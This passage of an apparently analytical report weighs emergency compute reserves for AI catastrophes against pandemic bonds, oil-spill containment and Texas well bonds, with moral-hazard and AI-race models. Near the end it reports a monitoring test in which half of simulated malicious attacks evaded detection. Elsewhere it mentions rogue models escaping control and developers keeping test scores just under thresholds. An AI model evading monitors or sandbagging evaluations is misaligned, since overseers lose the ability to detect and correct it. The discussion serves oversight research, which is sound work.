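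They could, however, insist on strict conditions. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, explains that private investors wanted a "watertight, objective, and legally binding description" of when they would lose their money. For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases, and laboratories had confirmed more than 20 percent of the total;
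- at least 250 people had died in the countries that the World Bank lends to;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- the number of cases in those countries was growing exponentially.

An independent company, AIR Worldwide, checked the figures, so neither the investors nor the World Bank could decide the matter themselves.

### Why the insurance did not pay for Ebola in Congo

In August 2018 an Ebola outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The insurance would pay $45 million once 250 people had died, but only if at least 20 people had also died in a second country. By December 2018 deaths in Congo had passed the payout threshold but other conditions had not been met, according to Artemis, a publication that tracks catastrophe bonds. By July 2019 about 1,700 people had died in Congo. Only four had died in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing.

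The cash window did help. Its steering body gave $50 million for this outbreak in 2019 and $11.4 million for a smaller one in Congo the year before. It could send money within days of approving a request.

Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, defend the trigger by arguing that the insurance was for epidemics affecting several countries. They think critics should have objected to that choice, not to how the trigger measured it. This is fair to the people who wrote the formula, but it doesn't justify the facility, because outbreaks are cheapest to contain before they spread, and this insurance could pay only after an outbreak had killed 20 people in a second country.

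A count of deaths also depends on how well a country records them. Tacheva and colleagues note that countries with weak health systems have trouble recording every case, so the countries that most need help may be the slowest to qualify for it. The trigger could also affect what governments do. Madhav and colleagues suggest that a government might take only half-hearted measures against an outbreak if it expected a payment once they failed. The prospect of payment might also lead it to look harder for cases, which would be more useful.

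### The payment for COVID-19

The insurance did pay for COVID-19, but slowly.

| Date | What happened | Days since China's report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | China told the WHO about the outbreak | 0 |
| 30 January 2020 | The WHO declared an international emergency | 30 |
| 24 March | The 12-week waiting period ended | 84 |
| 31 March | The first period that met the growth condition began | 91 |
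| 17 April | AIR Worldwide reported that the outbreak met every condition | 108 |
| 27 April | The steering body divided the money among 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The World Bank had transferred all the money | 274 |

The insurance paid $195.84 million, less than half of its $425 million in cover but the most it could pay for a coronavirus. The World Bank had divided the cover into two classes. Class B, worth $150 million, covered coronaviruses in full, along with Ebola and several other diseases. Only a sixth of Class A's $275 million, about $45.8 million, could go to a coronavirus, and the remaining $229 million could only have paid for a new kind of influenza.

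Each country received between $1 million and $15 million, with an average of about $3 million. The World Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions, which suggests that the money was early for them. Meenan replies that those 4,653 cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a serious crisis had been clear much sooner. Meenan's point is stronger, especially because many of these countries could not yet test widely. The World Bank also took more than five months after the trigger to transfer all the money.

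Meenan blames much of the delay and confusion on the growth condition. Early case reports are erratic, so the formula needed 12 weeks of data, and AIR Worldwide needed two more weeks of data to calculate the result. If the pattern of reported cases had been slightly different, the insurance might not have paid at all. Meenan suspects the condition was partly meant to reduce cost, because donors pay lower premiums when a payout is less likely. A buyer can easily mistake such a policy for a bargain, and can make the same mistake with a compute reserve that is cheap because its terms make it hard to use.

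Tacheva and colleagues report that Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake". That seems too harsh about its finances, since the payout was 1.8 times the premiums donors had paid, but it is easier to defend as a criticism of the facility's speed, which was the reason for creating it.

The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and it closed the whole facility the following April. A newer body, the Pandemic Fund, relies more on judgement. Its board considers emergency financing mainly when the WHO declares an international emergency (Pandemic Fund, 2025). In 2020 the WHO did so 78 days before AIR Worldwide's report. But the board still has to decide whether to pay, and the WHO has not always applied its own criteria consistently. Madhav and colleagues warn that under such flexible rules, countries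 may struggle to predict which outbreaks will qualify.

For AI, the most useful feature is having both an automatic payment and a smaller fund that people can spend at their discretion, since money from the smaller fund reached Congo when the insurance money did not. The numerical thresholds are harder to copy, because the World Bank could set them using records of past epidemics and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

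### The oil industry's containment company

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico. The well then leaked for 87 days, partly because BP, its operator, had no equipment ready to stop a leak a mile underwater. BP's engineers had to design and build much of what they needed while the oil was flowing.

That July, four of BP's competitors (ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell) committed a billion dollars to a new non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company. BP joined soon afterwards and contributed equipment from its spill response. The whole industry had an interest in the project because the US government had suspended deepwater drilling for every company after BP's accident.

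The containment company's main tool is a capping stack, a set of valves that a ship lowers onto a leaking well. Closing the valves stops the flow. If the pressure might burst the well below the seabed, engineers can leave the valves partly open and pipe the oil up to ships. The first version of the system, ready in February 2011, worked in up to 8,000 feet of water and could collect 60,000 barrels a day, roughly the rate of the Deepwater Horizon leak. A later version raised these limits to 10,000 feet and 100,000 barrels a day.

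#### Access as a condition of drilling

The government lifted its suspension in October 2010, but the next month the regulator notified companies that it would check whether each applicant for a deepwater permit had access to containment equipment and could deploy it. Noble Energy received the first permit under these rules on 28 February 2011. It relied on a rival service run by Helix, a contractor that had worked on the BP spill. The government wrote the requirement into its regulations in 2016.

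A drilling company could meet the requirement by joining the Marine Well Containment Company, paying it for access to its equipment, or using Helix. The containment company keeps equipment specifically for emergencies, while Helix relies partly on ships that do other work until someone needs them. These arrangements resemble two of the options for a compute reserve.

In July 2012 the government also had Shell run an exercise in which the crew lowered the containment company's capping stack almost 7,000 feet to the seabed, attached it to a simulated well and tested it under pressure. This was a much better test than the 2024 discussion exercise for the American computing reserve. But the stack has apparently never had to stop a real leak, and a damaged well surrounded by wreckage would be harder to cap than a simulated one.

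#### Did companies drill differently?

The requirement probably changed how companies design some wells. Before issuing a drilling permit, the regulator asked whether the well's steel lining and the surrounding rock could withstand the pressure if a crew closed the capping stack. If they could not, the company had to strengthen the design or show that it could collect the escaping oil.

It is much harder to tell whether companies became more careful about preventing blowouts. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the containment company. The government introduced new rules on well design, cementing and safety management at about the same time, and every oil company saw BP run up more than $60 billion in costs. Any improvement in safety after 2010 could have come from the new rules or from fear of similar costs. Companies might also have taken more risk because help was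 available, but that effect would be just as hard to isolate.

Companies are required to have access to the equipment, so their access is not evidence of their intentions. The equipment also does not prevent explosions. The 11 workers killed on the Deepwater Horizon would have died even if a capping stack had been waiting in port. If crews took ten days to cap a similar well, about 600,000 barrels could escape first, more than twice what the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled in 1989.

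A government could do the same with frontier developers by making tested access to outside emergency compute a condition of releasing a model. Capping stacks are a poor guide to how well this would work, because one stack fits many wells, while a compute reserve needs the weights and software of each model. Thieves can also copy a model to machines that no one knows about, whereas an oil leak stays in one place.

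### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

A company that finishes with an oil or gas well is supposed to plug it so that oil and salt water don't leak into groundwater. A small company can avoid this expense by going bankrupt, which leaves the state with an "orphan" well to plug. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) calls this the judgment-proof problem. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to worry about damage beyond that amount.

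In 2001 Texas extended an earlier, partial requirement to make every oil producer provide a bond or similar guarantee. A producer could deposit its own money or pay an insurer to provide the guarantee. The insurer would check the producer's finances and safety record before setting a price, so a risky producer would pay more or fail to find an insurer.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to study what happened next. Most of the producers were tiny. Four-fifths took in less than about $1.05 million a year, and the smallest fifth less than $27,000.

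#### The comparison

Companies became subject to the bond requirement at different times. Each had to renew its operating licence every year in a month the state assigned, and it needed a bond from its first renewal after the rule took effect in March 2002. In September 2002, for example, a company with an April renewal already had a bond, while one with a December renewal did not. Boomhower could therefore compare similar companies facing the same oil price and general rules.

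The design is strong because companies could not choose their months. Companies with different months also had similar average output and numbers of leases (the areas in which they had the right to produce). Among the smallest 80 percent of companies, output fell by about 5 percent once the requirement applied to them. Boomhower ran the same test on the three years before and the three years after, and found that renewing a licence had no measurable effect.

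Many small companies left the industry altogether. The table shows the percentage that left in each year, counting from March to February.

| Size of company | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

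The largest companies left at almost the same rate as the year before. This fits the judgment-proof problem, because they already had a lot to lose from an accident and the bond gave them little new reason for care. Not all the small companies that left abandoned their leases. Leases were unusually likely to change hands in the two months before a company's renewal and in the renewal month. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the production. Some expensive production stopped, but it may have cost society more than it was worth.

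#### Fewer abandoned wells

After the rule, companies leaving the industry orphaned about three wells a month, down from about 16. The number of orphan wells per lease fell from about 0.08 to about 0.025. Violations of the state's rules became roughly 23 percent less common. The American Economic Association notes that violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones.

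The evidence for these environmental gains is a little weaker than that for output. A company that quit during the first year instead of renewing its licence never had to post a bond, so Boomhower compared the wells orphaned by companies that left before March 2003 with those orphaned by later leavers. Something else could have changed between the two periods, but a general cause, such as a higher oil price, should have affected large companies too, and they showed little change.

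The rule may also have driven out some careful small companies that could not afford the bond. An insurer charges for its own expenses and profit as well as the risk it takes on, and a company without an insurer must tie up its own cash. According to the American Economic Association, however, the small drillers that left the market were those with the worst environmental records.

#### Bonds that are too small

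Texas still has many orphan wells. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reported more than 6,000 and blamed low bond amounts. Under the rules of that period, a company with 100 or more wells could cover them all with a $250,000 bond, or at most $2,500 a well. Plugging a well can cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, plugging 100 wells would cost $3 million, and the bond would cover about 8 percent of that.

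Abandoning the wells would save the company far more than it would lose by forfeiting the bond, so the bond fails Raub's test for a hostage. The bond was more demanding for very small companies. A company with ten or fewer wells needed a $25,000 bond, close to a full year's revenue for even the largest company in the smallest fifth. It did not have to put up the full amount itself if an insurer would back it, but the insurer had to believe that the company would plug its wells.

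Companies may also be able to delay having to plug a well. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that companies often keep a well producing a minimal amount of oil instead of paying to plug it. Industry analysts and environmental advocates had heard claims that some companies report the bare minimum to avoid plugging. When landowners complained about one lease, the state regulator answered that all its wells were producing. Any trigger that depends on a company's own figures creates the same incentive, and an AI developer could keep a model's test scores just below a threshold.

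A bond for frontier developers would give an insurer a financial reason to examine their safety before anything went wrong. But insurers in Texas could learn from thousands of companies and a long history of ordinary losses, while only a handful of companies build frontier models and none has yet caused a catastrophe. A catastrophe could also cost more than any of these companies is worth, so even the largest developer, like a small Texas driller, could be unable to pay for the damage.

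## Whether a safety reserve makes developers take more risk

An emergency reserve reduces the damage from each accident, but total damage can still rise if the reserve makes accidents more frequent. This is the moral hazard argument. For an AI developer, it depends on four claims:

- The reserve reduces the loss that the developer itself would suffer in an accident.
- The developer notices this and takes it into account.
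- Being careful costs the developer time or money.
- Outsiders can't see how careful a developer is, so they can't limit their help to careful ones.

All four have to be true. For example, a developer that gains nothing from the reserve has no reason to change its behaviour, and a holder who could spot carelessness could exclude careless developers in advance.

### A worked example

Suppose care costs a developer 30 and cuts the risk of an accident from 6 percent to 2 percent. An accident costs the developer 1,000. The developer's expected cost is 50 with care (30 plus 2 percent of 1,000) and 60 without it, so the developer is careful.

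With a reserve that halves the damage from any accident, both to the developer and to everyone else, care now costs the developer 40 in total and carelessness costs 30, so the developer stops being careful. Expected harm to society rises from 2 percent of the full loss to 3 percent, because accidents are half as damaging but three times as likely.

| Share of the loss the reserve removes | Developer's expected cost with care | Developer's expected cost without care | What the developer does | Expected social harm (share of full loss) |
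|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60 | Takes care | 2% |
| 20% | 46 | 48 | Takes care | 1.6% |
| 50% | 40 | 30 | Takes no care | 3% |
| 80% | 34 | 12 | Takes no care | 1.2% |

A reserve that removes less than a quarter of the loss reduces harm slightly, because it is too weak to change the developer's behaviour. A reserve that removes between a quarter and two thirds makes the developer careless enough that society would be better off without it. Above two thirds, the developer is still careless, but the reserve removes enough of the loss to reduce harm overall.

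Moral hazard depends as much on the cost of care as on the strength of the reserve. With a reserve that halves the loss, it occurs only if care costs between 20 and 40. Below 20, the developer stays careful even with the reserve. Above 40, it would be careless without the reserve too, so the reserve cuts expected harm from 6 percent of the full loss to 3 percent. A reserve is therefore most likely to backfire with developers that are careful today but barely find it worthwhile.

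### Do the four claims hold for AI?

The terms of a reserve determine how much it reduces the developer's own loss from an accident. Compute that the developer can use to repair its model reduces that loss directly. But even compute that goes only to hospitals and outside investigators would limit the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) counts emergency containment by a government among the costs that a company causing a disaster can pass on to others. The reserve's holder could bill the developer afterwards, but the developer would still have avoided the expense of keeping its own equipment and staff ready.

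Developers would know about a reserve they had helped to negotiate, but they might not weigh it correctly. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, cites research showing that people often treat very small risks as zero and that founders of technology start-ups tend to be overconfident. If the developer in the example thought its risks were half their true size, it would expect care to save only 20, less than the 30 it costs, so it would be careless with or without a reserve. Overconfidence therefore weakens the moral hazard argument, but only because the developer is already careless.

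According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified AI race in which participants based their choices partly on whether their opponent had just played safe, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game cannot show how a company would behave with billions of dollars at stake, but the result suggests that a reserve may influence developers less than their rivals do.

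Outsiders can measure how much compute a developer uses more easily than they can tell what it is for. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, and that the same work can be both. But the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI can see much more than outsiders could before, so the purpose of compute is becoming easier to judge at companies that let them in.

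### Catastrophes that would also ruin the developer

A developer might argue that a reserve gives it no reason to relax, because nobody can insure it against a catastrophe that kills its staff or destroys its business. The argument holds for payments made after the event. In the example, suppose the reserve can't help with the most severe accidents but halves the expected loss from the rest. If the severe accidents account for more than half of the developer's expected loss of 1,000, the developer stays careful.

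The reply is less convincing if the reserve might prevent the catastrophe, for example by helping investigators contain a rogue model before it spreads. The developer would then face a smaller chance of ruin from the same behaviour and might take more risks, like a driver who speeds up after fitting better brakes. This is called risk compensation. Unlike moral hazard, it doesn't depend on moving a loss to someone else, so it can affect even a developer that would bear the whole loss.

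Even without a safety reserve, fear of ruin may not make developers careful enough. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide resources between speed and safety. When there are enough competitors, companies in the model keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them anyway, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda put it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

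### When more safety leads to more racing

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) examines risk compensation between two states racing to deploy a powerful technology. In each period, each state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. Waiting gives each state a chance to learn more. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity.

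In one example, enmity is 0.3, and one state knows more than the other. Both states can settle on waiting if each deployment of the most capable version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most capable version they can. An improvement that cut the chance from 21 percent to 16 percent could therefore lead both states to stop waiting and raise the total risk of disaster. An emergency reserve that made a failed deployment easier to contain might have the same effect.

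Further improvements do eventually reduce the total risk, because once both states are deploying their most capable versions, neither has a riskier option left. More hostile states reach this point sooner, since bitter rivals will gamble even on a dangerous technology. This matches the worked example, where a reserve can only help if the developer is already careless.

These results assume that there are only two states, that each can see how much the other knows, and that both prefer losing the race to suffering a disaster. Stafford and colleagues also consider the least dangerous outcome the states could settle on, and real rivals might do worse.

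*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and once the more advanced company gets ahead of it, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible. For the kind of stable outcome the paper mainly studies, only a race is possible when the danger is low, and only pacing, in which the companies avoid getting too far ahead of safety knowledge, is possible when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen.

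Their formulas make it possible to compare the two outcomes. Suppose the companies are level with each other and with safety knowledge, and the yearly risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever they are ahead of it. If both race, their profits grow at rate *m*. If both keep pace with safety, which advances at a fraction *g* of racing speed, profits grow at *gm*. Pacing is better for both companies when

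$$\lambda > (1-g)\,m$$

Pacing is better for developers when the yearly risk of disaster is higher than the extra growth they would get from racing. Suppose racing would make profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety advances at half of racing speed (*g* = 0.5). Pacing is then better if the risk is above 5 percent a year, so a reserve that cut the risk from 8 percent to 4 percent would make racing the better choice. If the same compute went into safety research instead and raised *g* to 0.8, pacing would be better at any risk above 2 percent. Compute could therefore encourage racing if companies count on it in an emergency, but discourage racing if it helps safety research catch up.

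This seems to contradict Stafford and colleagues, but the two models involve different kinds of safety improvement. In Stafford and colleagues' model, an improvement makes it less dangerous to deploy a technology now, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, faster safety progress means that a company gives up less by waiting. An emergency reserve looks more like the first kind.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models until they deploy them, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A holder could reduce this problem by requiring regular reports on unreleased models, if rivals also learned the results.

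Developers may already be moving too fast for moral hazard to make much difference. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three developers during the period between the automation of AI engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real risk, but the mechanism is plausible, since each developer gains from arriving first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If real races resemble this one, most developers already think being careful would slow them down too much, and a reserve would probably do more good than harm.

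A reserve could even slow the race if it worked as a hostage that made a developer's promise to be careful believable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should slow down when one developer credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model they slow down only partly, so a commitment by one developer achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

### Giving developers cheaper compute

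A reserve can also act as a subsidy. If a developer knows that outsiders will supply compute for safety work in a crisis, it can move some of its own safety compute to building more capable models now. Restricting the reserve to safety work would not prevent this, because the developer is reallocating its own compute.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of compute affects safety. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. More performance improves its chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe. For one developer,

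$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute it spends on performance and safety, *p* is its performance, and *s* is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive its research is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The last number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

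When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if θ is smaller than that. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, the extra performance outweighs the extra safety work, and the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29 percent. If θ is 0.5, they rise by 19 percent. Nobody knows which case describes frontier AI, so it is unclear whether making compute cheaper for everyone would improve safety.

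A compute subsidy for a single developer can be worse than no subsidy, because a moderate one may only intensify the race. A large enough subsidy puts the developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. This result assumes that the developer wants only to win a fixed prize. A developer that valued more capable models for their own sake might keep spending on performance.

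If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise a developer that thinks safety is hard to achieve than a rival that thinks it is trivially easy. When their views are closer, subsidising the more worried one can backfire because its rival spends less effort on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically at many points but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions. The results are still a good reason not to give a company a reserve just because it seems slightly more responsible than its rivals.

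Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always bring AGI closer. When there are few companies, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each company can spend more on safety as well as speed. Beyond a critical number of competitors, the effect on safety reverses.

An emergency reserve also contributes nothing to early safety research if its compute sits idle until a crisis. In his study of compute allocation, Gan finds that safety research is most valuable early, because what researchers learn protects every later and more dangerous model. In one scenario, shifting compute from customers to safety research, with more shifted early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent.

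### Insurance and government rescues

Developers may expect a rescue even without a reserve, but so far the comparison has been with no help at all. Governments can't credibly promise to stand aside in a disaster, especially if they think an industry is vital to the economy or national security. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard" and expects it to grow as governments come to see AI as vital. In the worked example, a developer that expected the government to absorb more than a quarter of its loss would stop being careful even without a reserve.

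A formal reserve could reduce moral hazard if it replaced a free, unspoken promise with one that developers had to pay for. The American government's backstop programmes for terrorism and nuclear accidents offer some support for this. Trout credits both with getting companies to buy more private insurance.

But the same programmes charged roughly flat rates, so a company that reduced its risk did not pay less. Trout cites evidence that the terrorism programme made insurers less careful than similar programmes in other countries did. The US government phased out its direct financial guarantee for nuclear operators partly because of this concern and made the industry share more of the risk. Government flood insurance tries to charge according to risk but has struggled to set prices correctly.

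Private insurers, such as those that backed the Texas oil bonds, have more reason to check what their customers are doing and can make them pay part of each loss. Trout argues that for catastrophes the benefit of these checks can outweigh the harm done by the insurance, but admits that insurers have also helped customers hide damaging information. Trout's employer would benefit from more AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

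Trout found little evidence that the largest AI developers would be unable to pay for the losses they cause. This finding is less reassuring for the worst accidents than for ordinary ones, because Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about 20 billion dollars. Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone, because that insurer would have no independent reason to be strict.

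### False reassurance

A developer becomes less careful because it expects a reserve to work, but overseers can also do so because they trust a safeguard that will not work. The developer may know this and may have little reason to tell them.

For example, when Bev Turner of the British channel GB News asked President Donald Trump whether AI might turn against humanity, he said that people would "always have something to stop them" and described it as a little gear, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The interview aired on 3 September 2026, the Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported. Axios pointed out that there is no red button for AI, because powerful systems run on many computers at once.

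Earlier in the year Trump had said only that there "should be" a kill switch, without explaining how it would work or who would control it (Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI* (2026)). Congress had not created one by mid-September. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reports that he wrote then that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He had a point about regulatory power, since his administration had got two Claude models taken offline in June. But that worked because Anthropic obeyed, and the same power would not have stopped a model that had escaped its developer's control.

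An offhand remark does not show that officials relaxed their oversight. To illustrate the danger, suppose a developer takes care only when inspected. Inspections cost 200 and cut the risk of an accident from 6 percent to 2 percent, and an accident would cost society 10,000. Inspections therefore prevent an expected loss of 400, which is more than they cost.

Now suppose an outsider gains the power to shut the developer's models down. An overseer who believes a shutdown would prevent 80 percent of the damage expects inspections to reduce harm by only 80, and cancels them. If the belief is correct, the overseer is right to save the money. But if a shutdown would prevent only 20 percent of the damage, expected harm rises to 480, from 200 before the shutdown power existed. A shutdown power that does some good can therefore leave society worse off if people greatly overestimate how much damage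 it would prevent.

### Deposits, fees and entry conditions

The simplest remedy for moral hazard is to make the developer lose something whenever it has an accident. In the worked example, care reduces the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points, so it is worth its cost of 30 only if an accident costs the developer more than 750. A reserve that halves the loss lowers the developer's cost per accident to 500, which is too little to justify care. Care becomes worthwhile again if the developer forfeits a deposit of more than 250 whenever anyone uses the reserve. With a deposit of 300, the developer's expected total cost is 46 with care and 48 without it. Expected social harm falls to 1 percent of the full loss, half what it was without a reserve.

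The deposit should also be below 500. Above that, a careful developer would prefer no reserve, and after an accident it would rather suffer the full damage than lose its deposit by asking for help. Even a deposit of 300 could discourage a developer from asking if it thought the reserve would save it only 200 in that case. An outside evaluator should therefore be able to call on the reserve, or the developer should forfeit the deposit after any serious accident, whether or not anyone uses the reserve.

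The developer should pay in advance. American nuclear operators had long been obliged to share the cost of one another's major accidents, but payment was due only after an accident. Trout notes that they formed an effective body to regulate themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and after they had started paying premiums upfront. The Texas bonds also committed money before anything went wrong.

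If every use of the reserve came with an outside shutdown that cost the developer 300 in lost business, the developer would have the same incentives as with a deposit of 300. But if the holder ordered the shutdown only half the time, the expected penalty would be 150, which is too small.

Another remedy is to charge for access according to risk. In the example, a careful developer expects the reserve to save it 10 and a careless one expects to save 30, so those would be fair fees. Total costs would return to 50 for the careful developer and 60 for the careless one, making care cheaper again. A flat fee of 20 would leave carelessness cheaper, with a total cost of 50 compared with 60 for care.

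The risk-based fees would encourage care only if the auditor correctly classified developers as careful or careless more than 75 percent of the time. The holder could use a less accurate auditor by widening the gap between the fees, but careful developers would then pay more for the auditor's mistakes.

The holder could also refuse to admit careless developers. In the example, a careful developer with access to the reserve expects to pay 40, while a careless one expects to pay 30 if admitted and 60 if not. If the holder never excluded a careful developer by mistake, catching just over a third of careless ones would be enough to make care worthwhile. This looks easier than setting fees, but it works only if developers believe that the holder would refuse to help those it had excluded, even in a crisis. A government could avoid this problem by making the entry conditions a requirement for releasing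 a model, as American regulators did with deepwater drilling.

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan's study of AI races, the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast developers may develop AI. Its audits could supply the information needed for fees or entry conditions, but audits alone don't penalize carelessness.

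### Drills and published test results

Deposits and fees do little to prevent false reassurance and may make it worse, because a large deposit makes an arrangement look serious even if no one has tested it. Overseers need evidence that the reserve or shutdown works, and the best evidence short of a real emergency is a surprise drill.

Several successful drills are not enough to show that a mechanism is reliable. One that failed 26 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of passing ten independent drills. To rule out a failure rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, the holder would need about 59 successful drills and no failures. Technicians could test an automatic shutdown that often on a small system, but could not repeatedly take 10,000 GPUs away from their users. For a large reserve, overseers will have to accept more uncertainty and should continue their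 other inspections.

The details of a test can be much more informative than a single success rate. Anthropic reported that its automated monitoring caught 50 percent of malicious behaviour in a test with 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the fuller results show that half the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials and that the monitoring caught only eight every time. An attacker who found one of the undetected methods might be able to use it repeatedly. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

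Publishing such results helps overseers judge how much to rely on a safeguard, but good results can encourage developers to take more risk. In the worked example, a developer that thinks the reserve has a 40 percent chance of working expects it to remove 20 percent of the loss, and stays careful. The developer becomes careless if successful drills convince it that the reserve will definitely work. The holder should therefore have a deposit or risk-based fees in place before it shows how well the reserve works. Investors' confidence in the European Central Bank's promise had a similar side effect, since it strengthened banks that then lent more to failing companies.
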